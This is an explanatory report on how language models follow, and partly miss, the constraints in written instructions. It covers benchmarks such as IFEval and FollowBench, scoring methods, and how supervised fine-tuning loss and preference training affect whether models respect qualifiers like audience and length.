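# Why language models still miss parts of an instruction after supervised fine-tuning, and what preference training changes

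## What does following an instruction involve, and how are models trained to do it?

Instruction following is a language model's ability to do what a written request asks, within any limits it sets. A common example is "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences". It comes from OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the post that introduced InstructGPT, a version of the company's language model GPT-3 trained further to follow instructions.

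OpenAI published two models' replies to a request to explain the moon landing to a 6 year old. GPT-3, which had learned only to continue text, produced four more requests of the same kind. The first was "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old", and the others asked about relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT answered, "People went to the moon, and they took pictures of what they saw", and added that they sent the pictures home for everyone to see.

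The following reply is invented, for comparison:

> In July 1969 NASA's Apollo 11 mission achieved the first crewed lunar landing. The lunar module Eagle descended to the Sea of Tranquillity with Neil Armstrong and Edwin Aldrin aboard, while Michael Collins remained in orbit in the command module. The crew collected about 21.5 kilograms of lunar material for geological analysis.

It is accurate, on topic and three sentences long. Hardly any six-year-old would understand it.

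### The parts of a request

The task in this request is to explain the moon landing. The form is the kind of text that would complete the task, here explanatory prose. A qualifier limits how the model should do the task, and this request has two: the reader (a six-year-old) and the length (a few sentences).

GPT-3's output fails on form because it lists requests instead of explaining anything. Every line repeats the words "to a 6 year old", so the qualifier did affect the text, but only as a pattern to copy. The encyclopaedic reply gets the task, form and length right but is not written for a 6 year old. InstructGPT's answer suits the child, but it is a single sentence and the request asked for a few, so even OpenAI's showcase example misses a qualifier, though the miss is harmless.

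Researchers usually call qualifiers "constraints" and separate them from the task in much the same way. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VerIF*, define an instruction as a task description plus a set of constraints, all of which an answer has to satisfy. *SEQUOR* (2026), a test of constraint following over several turns of conversation, sorts users' messages into tasks and constraints and allows for messages with no task, such as a greeting. The separation goes back at least to InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had the contractors who judged their models' answers record separately whether an answer failed at the task and whether it satisfied a constraint in the instruction. The encyclopaedic reply would pass on the task and fail on the constraint.

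Papers agree less on how to classify the intended reader. *SEQUOR* puts "a young audience" under style rules, together with tone. *EIFBENCH* (2025), a benchmark of very complex instructions, counts the audience as part of the situation, along with preconditions and background information. *SEIF* (2026) makes audience a separate type, with a poem for a six-year-old as the example. *Step-by-Step Mastery* (2025) lists control of language complexity under style, though that is most of what writing for a child requires. A model's "style" score may therefore include how well it writes for its audience on one benchmark but not on another, and comparing the two scores requires looking at the test items.

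### Hard and soft constraints

Constraints can also be hard or soft. A simple program can check whether an answer meets a hard constraint, while checking a soft one takes judgement. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) gives a JSON format (a standard layout for data), three bullet points and a length of exactly 100 words as examples of hard constraints, and a particular emotional tone as an example of a soft one.

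"To a 6 year old" is clearly a soft constraint. "In a few sentences" falls between hard and soft, because a program can count sentences, but only after someone has decided how many make a few. A request for three sentences would be a hard constraint. Usage also varies, and *SEIF* lists word and sentence counts among its soft constraints.

The distinction between hard and soft constraints matters because they need different checkers, which are not equally accurate. Peng and colleagues tested checkers on pairs of answers to the same instruction, where the worse answer broke either only hard constraints or only soft ones. Program code picked the better answer in 60.6% of the hard cases and 13.2% of the soft ones. QwQ-32B, a language model trained to reason before answering, did so in 31.5% and 48.1%. (Scores can fall below half presumably because a checker that finds no difference between two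 answers earns no credit.) The language model did worst on lengths and keywords, which Peng and colleagues attribute to a possible weakness in counting. Even on soft constraints, where it did much better than code, it got more than half the pairs wrong. Any experiment that relies on a model to judge soft constraints inherits that model's errors, so its results need more caution than a word count does.

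### The training stages

Training starts with next-token prediction, in which a model learns from a vast body of text to give high probability to whichever token, a word or piece of a word, comes next. The result is called a base model, and nothing in its training favours answering a request over continuing it. O'Connor (2025), in *Instructions and Alignment*, reproduces an example from the textbook by Daniel Jurafsky and James Martin in which a model asked to translate "The small dog" into French continued in English with "The small dog crossed the road." A base model may well still have the knowledge needed to answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with state governors,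 executive orders and fragments of web pages.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the same kind of prediction on demonstrations, each of which pairs a request with one example answer. Lambert explains that developers normally leave the request's tokens out of the training signal, so the model learns to write answers rather than requests. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts at this stage, with demonstrations written by contractors. SFT datasets have since grown much larger. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had about 2.2 million examples, with much of the material coming from OpenAI's models.

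Preference training uses preference pairs, each made when a person or another model marks the better of two answers to the same request. The lecture slides *Instruction Finetuning and Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback for LLM* compare InstructGPT's answer to the moon-landing request with a passage that describes the Moon as a natural satellite but does not cover the landing. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine answers per prompt and trained a reward model on the rankings to score answers numerically. They then trained the language model to produce higher-scoring answers using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the pairs without a separate reward model. Olmo 3 Instruct was trained with DPO on about 260,000 pairs.

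Many recent models are also trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward comes from checking an answer against a stated condition. The order of stages varies. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes Apertus 1.5 8B, another open model, which went through supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, then DPO and a final alignment stage. Lambert reports that several developers in 2026 start with shared supervised fine-tuning, train specialist models from the result, and then train one final model to reproduce what the specialists do. DeepSeek V4 had more than ten specialists.

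Base models have changed as well. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, added instruction data to the later part of base training to prepare the model for the stages that follow. GPT-3's list of requests is typical of a base model from 2020, but a current one may respond differently.

### Which failures count as persistent

In this report, a failure persists when a model can do the task and has been trained on demonstrations, but its answer still breaks a condition stated in the request. The encyclopaedic reply would be a clear case if it came from a fine-tuned model that could write for a child.

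The word "stated" excludes unspoken intentions, such as truthfulness, which Ouyang and colleagues also wanted their models to respect. They acknowledged that their contractors, who had not written most of the prompts, might misread what a user wanted. A condition written in the request leaves less room for such disputes, though a phrase like "a few" still leaves some.

A model may miss an instruction because it can't follow it, or because it can but often doesn't, and a single answer doesn't show which. One way to find out is to let the model try repeatedly. Peng and colleagues did this on IFEval, a benchmark of hard constraints, with two models that had been through supervised fine-tuning, Tülu 3 SFT and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. When they counted an instruction as followed if any of 64 attempts complied, scores were more than 20% higher than with one attempt. So the models were able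 to follow a good share of the instructions they missed at first, but most of the time they didn't.

This is decent evidence, but a model whose answers vary in length may well land under a word limit by luck at least once in 64 attempts. The test is more informative for constraints that are hard to meet by accident. Models may also be partly unable to count, given how badly QwQ-32B did when it had to check lengths.

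The small amount of training involved is a more general reason to expect that the ability is often present. OpenAI estimated that InstructGPT's extra training used less than 2% of the compute and data of GPT-3's original training, and suggested that it mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to draw out with prompts alone. Lambert takes a similar view of lighter training recipes but doubts that it holds for the most advanced models, whose later training stages now use far more compute. This argument is therefore weaker for current models than it was in 2022, and repeated attempts are a better test of whether the ability is present.

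Refusals also need to be counted separately from broken constraints. A model that declines to help with a dangerous request will miss the task and probably every qualifier in it, but its developer may have trained it to refuse. Counting such refusals as broken constraints would understate how well a cautious model follows instructions. OpenAI discussed refusal as a separate research problem, since a model that follows instructions more readily also follows harmful ones more readily.

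### What "instruction-tuned" can mean

Lambert uses "instruction tuning" as another name for supervised fine-tuning. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) also distinguishes instruction tuning from preference tuning and reasoning training, and classifies the early open models Alpaca and Dolly as "Instruct". But *Teuken-7B-Base & Teuken-7B-Instruct* (2024), a paper on a European model, describes instruction tuning as supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. Both uses are common, and a model's name seldom shows which one applies.

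| Model | Training after the base model | Source |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | Supervised fine-tuning only | *Interactive Natural Language Processing* |
| text-davinci-003 | Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning from human feedback | *Interactive Natural Language Processing* |
| Teuken-7B-Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | *Teuken-7B-Base & Teuken-7B-Instruct* |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Two rounds of supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* |

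The first two rows describe OpenAI models whose names differ by one digit, and follow the survey *Interactive Natural Language Processing* (2023). The name "InstructGPT" is also ambiguous. Ouyang and colleagues use it for earlier versions, available to OpenAI's customers, that had learned only from demonstrations, but in their own results it means a model with preference training. OpenAI added in a footnote that the versions it offered customers in January 2022 were trained with a third, slightly different method. A researcher who tested "InstructGPT" through OpenAI's service may therefore not have tested the model in the paper.

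To interpret a result, readers therefore need to know how the model was trained. Suppose an instruction-tuned model is asked to write for a child and produces text that is too hard for the child to understand. If the model had only supervised fine-tuning, the result concerns the limits of training on demonstrations, and preference training might still fix the problem. If the model also had preference training, the result is evidence that preference training did not fix it.

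The most useful evidence comes from developers who release a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each training stage. Olmo and Apertus have these checkpoints, so *Represented but misread* could follow them step by step. For Google's Gemma 3 4B, it could compare only the base model with the finished "it" version, which combines the effects of all the later stages. Even with a checkpoint for every stage, the cause of a change can be unclear, because a new stage usually brings new data as well as a new method. For example, Ettinger and colleagues adjusted the preference data for Olmo 3 Instruct to encourage concise answers. If that model keeps to length limits better after DPO, the improvement may come from training on comparisons itself or from the push towards brevity, and the two checkpoints alone can't show which.

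## Which parts of a request do tuned models miss, and how is that measured?

Researchers find out which parts of a request a model misses by splitting the request into separate conditions and checking the answer against each one. The check is either a program or a yes-or-no question that a person or another model answers. Each kind of check misses errors that the other would catch.

### Checking with a program

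IFEval is the best-known test of this kind. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced it, using 25 types of instruction that a short program can check. The instructions cover keywords, length, layout, capital letters, punctuation, the language of the answer and its opening or closing words. Some are exclusions, such as a list of forbidden words or a ban on commas. Each of the 541 prompts attaches one or more of these instructions to an ordinary task. Zhou and colleagues filtered out illogical combinations and checked every prompt by hand, because a model's answer to a request for five paragraphs in under 20 words would not show how well it follows instructions.

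IFEval has a strict score and a loose one. Suppose the prompt says to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that line in bold. The asterisks break the exact match, so the answer fails the strict check. The loose check also tries versions of the answer without asterisks, without its first line and without its last line, in every combination, and passes the answer if any version complies. This keeps a harmless opening line such as "Sure, here it is:" from causing a failure. But an answer that exceeds its word limit can also pass, because deleting a line shortens it, so Zhou and colleagues treat the loose score as a supplement to the strict one.

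Instruction-level accuracy is the share of all instructions that the model followed, and prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts for which it followed every instruction. In November 2023, GPT-4, which had been through preference training, scored 83.6% on instructions and 76.9% on prompts under strict scoring. PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model whose training stages the paper does not describe, scored 55.8% and 43.1%. Loose scoring raised these figures by two to four points.

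A program gives consistent results, but it can only check conditions that can be written as code. One IFEval prompt combines a question about who built the first artificial ice rink with a limit of 487 words. The sample answer gives a name, a place and a year in about ten words, so it passes, and it would pass even if all three were wrong. Almost any answer to that question would also fit within the limit, so passing is weak evidence that the model took the limit into account.

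### Asking yes-or-no questions

*InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) breaks 500 requests into 2,250 yes-or-no questions. One request, which is broken into eight questions, asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, each starting with "CUSTOMER" and a number, and then a two-sentence summary. If any review has two sentences, the answer to the question about review length is no. A model's score is the share of questions that get a yes.

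Breaking requests up in this way makes human judges more consistent. Three experts compared models' answers to 50 of the requests, once using overall marks from 1 to 5 and once using the questions. Their agreement on which answer was better rose from 0.28 with overall marks to 0.53 with the questions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of the experts on 89% of the questions, so Qin and colleagues used it to judge the full benchmark.

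*FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) started with simple requests and added one condition at a time, up to five. For example, it took the question "How did US states get their names?" and asked for an answer in Shakespeare's style, then for a touch of humour as well. GPT-4 judged the open-ended answers. It was shown the whole series of requests, which helped it identify each added condition. It agreed with human judges in 88% of a sample of cases, compared with 79% when it didn't see the series.

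Model judges count poorly, so *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024) combines them with code. In its benchmark, ComplexBench, GPT-4 finds the relevant part of the answer, and code checks it against any definite rule, such as a length limit or required keywords. On questions with such rules, the combination agreed with people 95% of the time, compared with 82% for GPT-4 alone.

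A judge can also accept a claim just because the answer states it. One FollowBench request asks for three domestic animals that are not dogs and can swim, among other conditions. A model offered a cat, a rabbit and a hamster. GPT-4 correctly failed the answer because of the hamster, but the reason it gave for accepting the other two was that the answer mentions they can swim. It might have accepted the hamster too if the answer had made the same claim about it.

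### Which conditions models miss most

Vicuna-13B provides some of the clearest evidence on supervised fine-tuning alone. Its developers fine-tuned one of Meta's Llama models on conversations that people had posted to the site ShareGPT, and added no preference training. Most of those conversations were with ChatGPT, which had been through preference training, so Vicuna may have picked up some effects of that training by imitating ChatGPT's replies.

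The table gives Jiang and colleagues' results for Vicuna-13B. Each figure rests on only 22 to 30 requests.

| Type of condition | Met when it is the only one | Each met, on average, when there are five | All five met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 90.0% | 89.3% | 60.0% |
| Format | 86.7% | 70.7% | 30.0% |
| Situation | 68.2% | 54.5% | 40.9% |
| Content | 60.0% | 44.8% | 32.0% |

Vicuna did best on style conditions, and its success rate on each one barely fell as more were added. Its success rate on format conditions started almost as high but fell much more as they were added. The low scores for situation and content are harder to interpret because those groups include maths problems, code and the extraction of facts from documents. A model may fail such an item because it lacks the ability, even if it tried to respect the condition.

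Content ranks differently on InFoBench, where all six models that Qin and colleagues tested did best on content and style, less well on format, and worst on numbers and on linguistic rules such as writing in Victorian English. Here "content" mostly means covering a stated topic, which is much easier than extracting the right facts from a document. Vicuna-13B, the only one of the six without preference training, met 75.0% of the conditions in the harder half of the benchmark. Llama 2 70B Chat met 82.1% and GPT-4 met 89.1%, but both are also much larger.

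A fairer comparison is with Llama 2 13B Chat, which has the same size and base model as Vicuna but had preference training. In FollowBench, Llama 2 13B Chat met every style condition in 90.7% of requests, compared with 74.7% for Vicuna, averaged across requests with one to five conditions. The models were nearly level on format, at 66.7% and 64.7%. Preference training may help more with style than with format, but the models also learned from different demonstrations, so this comparison can't separate the causes.

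Across 15 chat models, Wen and colleagues found that length was the condition models met least often, at 41% on average and 53% for the best model. The same models used Markdown, a simple way to format text, correctly 86% of the time and kept to a stated topic 85% of the time. Length deserves its own category because ComplexBench counts both length and Markdown as "format", and an average for format hides this difference. The paper does not say which training stages each model had been through, and the results date from 2024.

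Instructions to leave something out are harder to assess because the benchmarks tend to group them with other conditions. IFEval puts forbidden words in the same group as required keywords, and FollowBench puts "do not talk about dogs" under content. A model could be much worse at excluding things than at including them without the group score showing it.

General measures of answer quality do not reveal these misses either. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compared ways of choosing a smaller, better set of demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning. The chosen sets improved scores for knowledge and answer quality, but training on the full data gave the best results on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark. According to the paper, this is because following instructions depends more on the variety of requests in the demonstrations than on the quality of each one.

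### Several conditions at once

Suppose a request has four conditions and a model meets each of them 85% of the time. If the conditions are independent, so that meeting one has no bearing on meeting another, the chance of meeting all four is

0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.52.

The model would then fail almost half of such requests, even though it rarely misses any one condition. With eight conditions, it would succeed 27% of the time.

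If the misses are not independent, the share of answers that meet all four conditions could be anywhere from 40% to 85%. It would be 85% if all the misses fell in the same answers, and 40% if no answer contained more than one miss, because each condition would then be missed in a different 15% of answers, for a total of 60%.

Measured rates of meeting every condition in a request are somewhat higher than they would be if the model met each condition independently. Given five style conditions, Vicuna-13B met each one 89.3% of the time. Independence would give 57% for all five, and the measured rate was 60%. For format conditions, independence would give 18%, and the measured rate was 30%. With 30 requests in each group, these gaps amount to about one request for style and four for format, so they are weak evidence by themselves.

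*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a larger test, which gave 14 recent models 1,245 tasks with one to three hard constraints each. Every model met all the constraints more often than expected if success on each constraint were independent, by 3 points on average with two constraints and by 6 points with three. Xu and colleagues attribute this to differences between tasks, since some tasks make all their constraints hard to meet.

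If half of all requests are easy, with each condition met 95% of the time, and half are hard, with each met 75% of the time, the average is still 85%. But the model meets all four conditions in 81% of the easy requests and 32% of the hard ones. That averages to about 57%, compared with 52% if every condition in every request were met 85% of the time. The misses cluster in the hard requests even though no condition affects any other.

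Conditions can also affect each other directly. *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes conditions that help each other, interfere with each other or have no meaningful effect on each other. In the moon-landing request, limiting the answer to a few sentences probably helps it suit a six-year-old, while requiring ten technical terms would make that harder.

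Some requests contain conditions that depend on each other. ComplexBench includes instructions to describe a painting in English if it shows an animal and in Chinese otherwise. A model that picks the wrong branch automatically fails every condition within it. For requests with nested choices, Wen and colleagues checked whether a model could handle every version of the same request, each leading to a different branch. GPT-4 got every version right for only 14.9% of these requests.

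Studies disagree on whether each constraint also becomes harder to meet as more are added. In ComplexIF, the share of individual constraints met stayed between 33% and 40% whether a task had one, two or three constraints. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) found that success on individual instructions fell as their number grew, as it did for Vicuna on format. ComplexIF stops at three hard constraints, so a decline may begin only beyond that number.

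*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reports that as conditions are added, the success rate on each one falls slowly while the rate of meeting all of them falls steeply. Models that meet individual conditions 45% of the time may complete only 12% of full tests. Multiplying the success rates for individual conditions produces a steep fall without any sudden change in the model, although the paper calls the fall a phase transition.

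Coding tasks show most directly that a model can do a task and still miss its conditions. In *When Instructions Multiply*, the share of programs that passed their tests stayed fairly stable as the number of instructions rose, but the share that passed and also followed every instruction dropped sharply. *SWE-IF* (2025) found that when there were three or more instructions, most advanced models followed all of them less than half the time. They did better when the instructions arrived over several rounds, which let them revise the code for each new one. Splitting a request into steps does not always help. GPT-3.5, a model with preference training, did slightly worse on ComplexBench when Wen and colleagues gave it the parts of a request one by one, and they suspect that early mistakes carried over into later steps.

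### When an instruction contradicts the usual task

A model may also ignore a single, simple instruction because it conflicts with what the task normally requires. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, tested this in a July 2026 study of small models using three tasks:

- In multiple-choice questions, they told the model to pick an incorrect option.
- In sentiment classification, they told it to give the opposite of a text's true sentiment.
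- In arithmetic word problems, they told it to return twice the correct answer.

They also gave each model the same items with normal instructions. To calculate the failure rate, they took the items that a model answered correctly under normal instructions and measured how often it gave the same answer when told to do something else. If a model normally answers 80 questions correctly, and still gives the correct option for 60 of them when told to choose a wrong one, its failure rate is 75%. This measure excludes items that the model couldn't solve, because a wrong answer on those might reflect a lack of knowledge rather than obedience to the instruction.

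Farajidizaji and Raina tested five sizes of Qwen3.5, from 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), with the optional reasoning mode switched off. They call the models instruction-tuned but do not list the training stages, so the results may also reflect training other than supervised fine-tuning. The table gives failure rates for one dataset per task, averaged over three wordings of the instruction.

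| Model size | Reading questions (RACE-Middle) | Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | Arithmetic (MAWPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 95.7% | 93.6% | 60.8% |
| 2 billion | 98.0% | 84.1% | 24.2% |
| 4 billion | 80.7% | 36.8% | 25.2% |
| 9 billion | 25.1% | 49.9% | 4.2% |
| 27 billion | 4.2% | 8.6% | 5.6% |

The smallest model answered 70% of the reading questions correctly under normal instructions, and it nearly always gave the same correct answers when told to answer incorrectly. The largest model rarely did this. But on MultiArith, another arithmetic dataset, the failure rate rose from 5.2% at 9 billion parameters to 17.7% at 27 billion.

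Wording made a large difference to the mid-sized models. On sentences from financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model failed 57% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 47 points across the three wordings. With a spread that wide, it must have complied almost every time with one wording and failed more than 80% of the time with another, so a test with a single wording could have made it look either very reliable or very unreliable.

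The arithmetic figures also understate how often models fail to follow the instruction, because the measure does not count it as a failure when a model returns neither the correct answer nor its double. The 2-billion-parameter model solved only about 11 of MultiArith's 180 problems under normal instructions, so its rate is based on very few problems.

### Scores in late 2026

Xu and colleagues report that leading models get nearly perfect scores on IFEval, so it no longer separates the best models. It can still help compare small models or successive training stages.

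ComplexIF, published in November 2026, is one attempt at a harder test. In each task with hard constraints, the user introduces the constraints over a conversation of four to ten user turns. The model writes only the final answer, which must satisfy all the constraints. Xu and colleagues kept a task only if GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 satisfied them all in at least one of eight attempts.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing 48.4% of these tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 31.5%, and the average over all 14 models was 25.1%. The paper tested finished releases and does not separate the effects of their training stages. It did not test the newest models of late 2026, so the best current score may be higher.

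Part of the difficulty comes from constraints that few users set, such as writing a story of 26 sentences that begin with the letters A to Z in order. Twelve of the models never managed it, and the two Gemini models together succeeded in 6 of 62 attempts.

The other half of ComplexIF uses more ordinary requirements, such as keeping to a persona or staying within a topic, and model judges check most of them. In this half, the models met 90.6% of individual conditions but passed only 53.0% to 76.5% of whole tasks, which average almost seven conditions each. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first. Changing the judge moved a model's score by 7 points on average but hardly affected the ranking, so these scores are more reliable for comparing models than for estimating how often a model fails.

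Models met constraints from the opening turn as often as recent ones, and ten-turn conversations were no harder than four-turn ones, so forgetting does not seem to explain the failures in conversations of this length. Longer conversations may differ. Xu and colleagues cite *SEQUOR*, which found that accuracy falls over 50 turns, especially when users keep adding constraints.

Letting a model reason before it answers helped more than making it bigger. Reasoning raised the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5's score on the tasks with hard constraints from 22.3% to 37.6%, but made its outputs much longer. Without reasoning, the 4-billion version met a single hard constraint 19.7% of the time and the 27-billion version 30.2%. Larger models in this family still lack precise control over the form of their answers, but they rarely ignore a plain instruction to answer wrongly. When Farajidizaji and Raina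 tested this instruction on reading questions, the failure rate fell from 80.7% for the 4-billion version to 4.2% for the 27-billion version.

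## Why can a fine-tuned model match the form of a request and miss its qualifiers?

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to predict demonstrations token by token, and a model can predict most of an answer's tokens well without using the qualifiers in the request. Every demonstration shows the form of an answer, so the model is likely to learn form early and qualifiers late or only in part. In one case, though, six extra demonstrations corrected much of this failure.

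### The supervised loss

Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower a number called the loss. In supervised fine-tuning, each token of the example answer adds the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. For one demonstration, the average loss per token is

L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the request, T is the number of tokens in the answer, yₜ is the token at position t, and the sum runs over all T positions. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, give the same formula for a whole dataset, averaging over every answer token in it. The request's tokens help to predict the answer but add nothing to the loss themselves.

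Loss computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. A token adds about 0.1 nats of loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 nats if the model gave it 0.1.

Take an invented demonstration, in which the moon-landing request has a 60-token answer written for a child. One model uses the words "to a 6 year old" and another ignores them. On most tokens they do equally well, because words such as "the" and "moon" are likely whoever the reader is. Suppose they differ on six tokens, where the answer has a simple word and an encyclopaedia would have a technical one. If the first model gives each simple word a probability of 0.45 and the second gives it 0.10, the second model pays an extra

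ln(0.45 / 0.10) ≈ 1.5 nats

each time. Over six tokens that comes to 9 nats, so the average loss on this answer rises by 9/60 = 0.15.

Now suppose that 2% of the demonstrations name an audience and all the answers are the same length. Ignoring the audience then raises the average loss over the whole dataset by only 0.02 × 0.15 = 0.003, which someone watching the loss during training would hardly notice.

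Getting the form wrong raises the loss far more. Suppose a model has not yet learned to answer requests and tends to continue them instead, as GPT-3 did, and that this adds 3 nats to the loss on each of the first five tokens of every answer. That is 15 nats per answer, or 0.25 per token for a 60-token answer. Because this happens in every demonstration, the average loss over the dataset also rises by 0.25 nats per token, more than 80 times the increase from ignoring the audience.

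Differences in length can widen the gap, because an average over all tokens gives long answers more weight. If the answers for a named audience have 60 tokens and the others have 600, the rise of 0.003 shrinks to about 0.0003. Real datasets can be just as uneven. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of 1,000 demonstrations. The 200 from the how-to site wikiHow average 1,811 tokens each and make up more than half of all the answer text.

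A small average does not mean that the qualifier has no effect on training, though. The 9-nat difference means that the model that uses the audience gives the complete answer about 8,000 times the probability that the other model does. Each demonstration like this pushes the model towards using the audience, but only one in 50 is like this. That makes 20 examples in a dataset of 1,000 and 44,000 in one of 2.2 million, the size of Olmo 3 Instruct's. Those 44,000 are plenty to learn from if they are varied enough.

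### Why models learn form first

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) measured how quickly a model picks up form. The researchers fine-tuned base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers, without adding any preference training. They compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same requests. The last column of the table compares two ChatGPT answers to the same request, which gives a rough ceiling for similarity.

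| Measure | Base LLaMA | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | ChatGPT again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answers | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Has an authoritative tone | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The models' imitation of ChatGPT's tone did not improve beyond the smallest amount of data shown. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 17 to 10. Crowd workers still rated about 70% of the imitations as equal to or better than ChatGPT's answers.

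Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitation improves how well a model sticks to instructions, but they did not count broken qualifiers. The correlation in length is the most relevant figure, because it means the models varied the length of their answers roughly as ChatGPT did, rather than giving every answer the same form. The list figure is weaker evidence, since a model that always wrote lists would score 100%.

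The model also learns qualifiers late because the loss formula conditions each prediction on the earlier tokens of the example answer as well as the request. If the answer begins "People went to the moon, and they took pictures", that opening already shows that the text is for a child, so the model can keep predicting simple words without using the request. This is why the worked example applies the extra 1.5 nats to only six tokens.

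When the model is in use, it has no example answer to supply those clues. It has to write the opening itself, and if it opens like an encyclopaedia, it will probably continue like one, because its own words are now the best evidence of the style.

### The best possible model would use every word

None of this means that the loss favours ignoring a qualifier. Write A for the qualifier, X for the rest of the request and Y for the answer. A model that uses the whole request can bring its expected loss per answer down to H(Y | X, A), the uncertainty about the answer that remains given X and A. A model that ignores A can do no better than H(Y | X). The difference,

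H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, A) = I(Y; A | X),

is the information that the qualifier carries about the answer. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the qualifier reveals nothing about the answer that the rest of the request doesn't already reveal.

Supervised fine-tuning would produce a model that uses every informative word in a request if it had unlimited demonstrations, a large enough model and perfect optimisation. If a real model ignores the audience named in a request, the cause must be too little data, gaps in what the data covers, or the way training ran.

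When data is limited, several rules may fit it equally well. If twenty demonstrations of writing for children are all about animals or the weather, "write simply about animals and the weather" predicts them as well as "write simply for children" does. Nothing in the data favors the second rule, and the difference shows only when someone asks about another topic, such as the moon landing.

Optimisation also matters, because developers do not always want the model with the lowest loss. When Zhou and colleagues trained LIMA, its perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) on 2,000 held-out examples rose while the quality of its answers, as rated by ChatGPT, improved. They therefore ignored the loss and picked a version by hand from between the fifth and tenth passes through the data. When developers choose a model this way, the properties of the lowest-loss model are only a rough guide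 to those of the model they release.

A model that imitated its demonstrations perfectly would also copy the writers' mistakes. If the writers exceeded one length limit in ten, the model would exceed limits about as often.

### What the demonstrations leave out

Demonstrations rarely show the same task under different qualifiers. LIMA's wikiHow examples pair a title such as "How to cook an omelette?" with a whole article, and no other example asks for the same recipe in two sentences. When choosing the 400 demonstrations from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, Zhou and colleagues excluded every answer shorter than 1,200 characters. A model trained on this data gets many examples of long answers but very few of answers shortened at the user's request.

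Two training examples that explain the moon landing, one to a six-year-old and one to an engineering student, would teach a model more about audiences than two examples on unrelated subjects. The requests would differ only in the intended reader, so the difference between the answers could not be due to the subject.

Demonstrations also never include a wrong answer. Raising the probability of the child's version lowers the probability of everything else, because probabilities add up to one, but it doesn't single out the encyclopaedic version as a mistake. A preference pair can do that by including the encyclopaedic version as the rejected answer.

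### Training with part of the request missing

Three groups have removed the wording of requests from the training data, and this harmed the models less than one might expect if fine-tuning mainly taught them to use that wording.

In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) fine-tuned Google's 770-million-parameter T5 model on a large collection of language tasks and tested it on tasks it had not seen. Each task normally comes with a written definition and some worked examples. In one experiment, they removed the definitions, leaving only the list of permitted labels for classification tasks. The resulting models did almost as well as models trained with full definitions. In another experiment, they replaced the worked examples with ones that had the right format but the wrong answer. This made almost no difference with up to 50 training items per task, but with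 200, models given correct examples did slightly better.

Much of the benefit of training seems to have come from learning which outputs were allowed. Training on one example per task raised the share of classification answers that were allowed labels from 27% to 97%. Accuracy rose from about 13% to 43%, but choosing an allowed label at random scored 42.6%.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about qualifiers, because its definitions described tasks rather than the intended reader or length. Kung and Peng also used stripped definitions in both training and testing, so the result does not show that a model trained on full definitions would ignore those definitions.

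A later test by Kung and Peng suggests that a model trained on varied demonstrations may well use the wording of its task definitions. They tested Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 varied demonstrations written by an OpenAI model. When they gave it stripped definitions, its score on open-ended tasks fell from 44.4 to 34.8 on Rouge-L, a measure of overlap with a reference answer. On classification tasks it lost only 3.4 points. Alpaca was therefore using the wording of the definitions, at least where a list of labels could not replace it.

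In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) went further and fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter base models, Llama 2 and an early OLMo, on LIMA's answers alone, without the requests. A judge model compared their responses with those of the same base models fine-tuned on both requests and answers. The answer-only models won about 43% of the comparisons, where 50% would mean equal quality. The base models without any fine-tuning won 2.4% and 4.7%.

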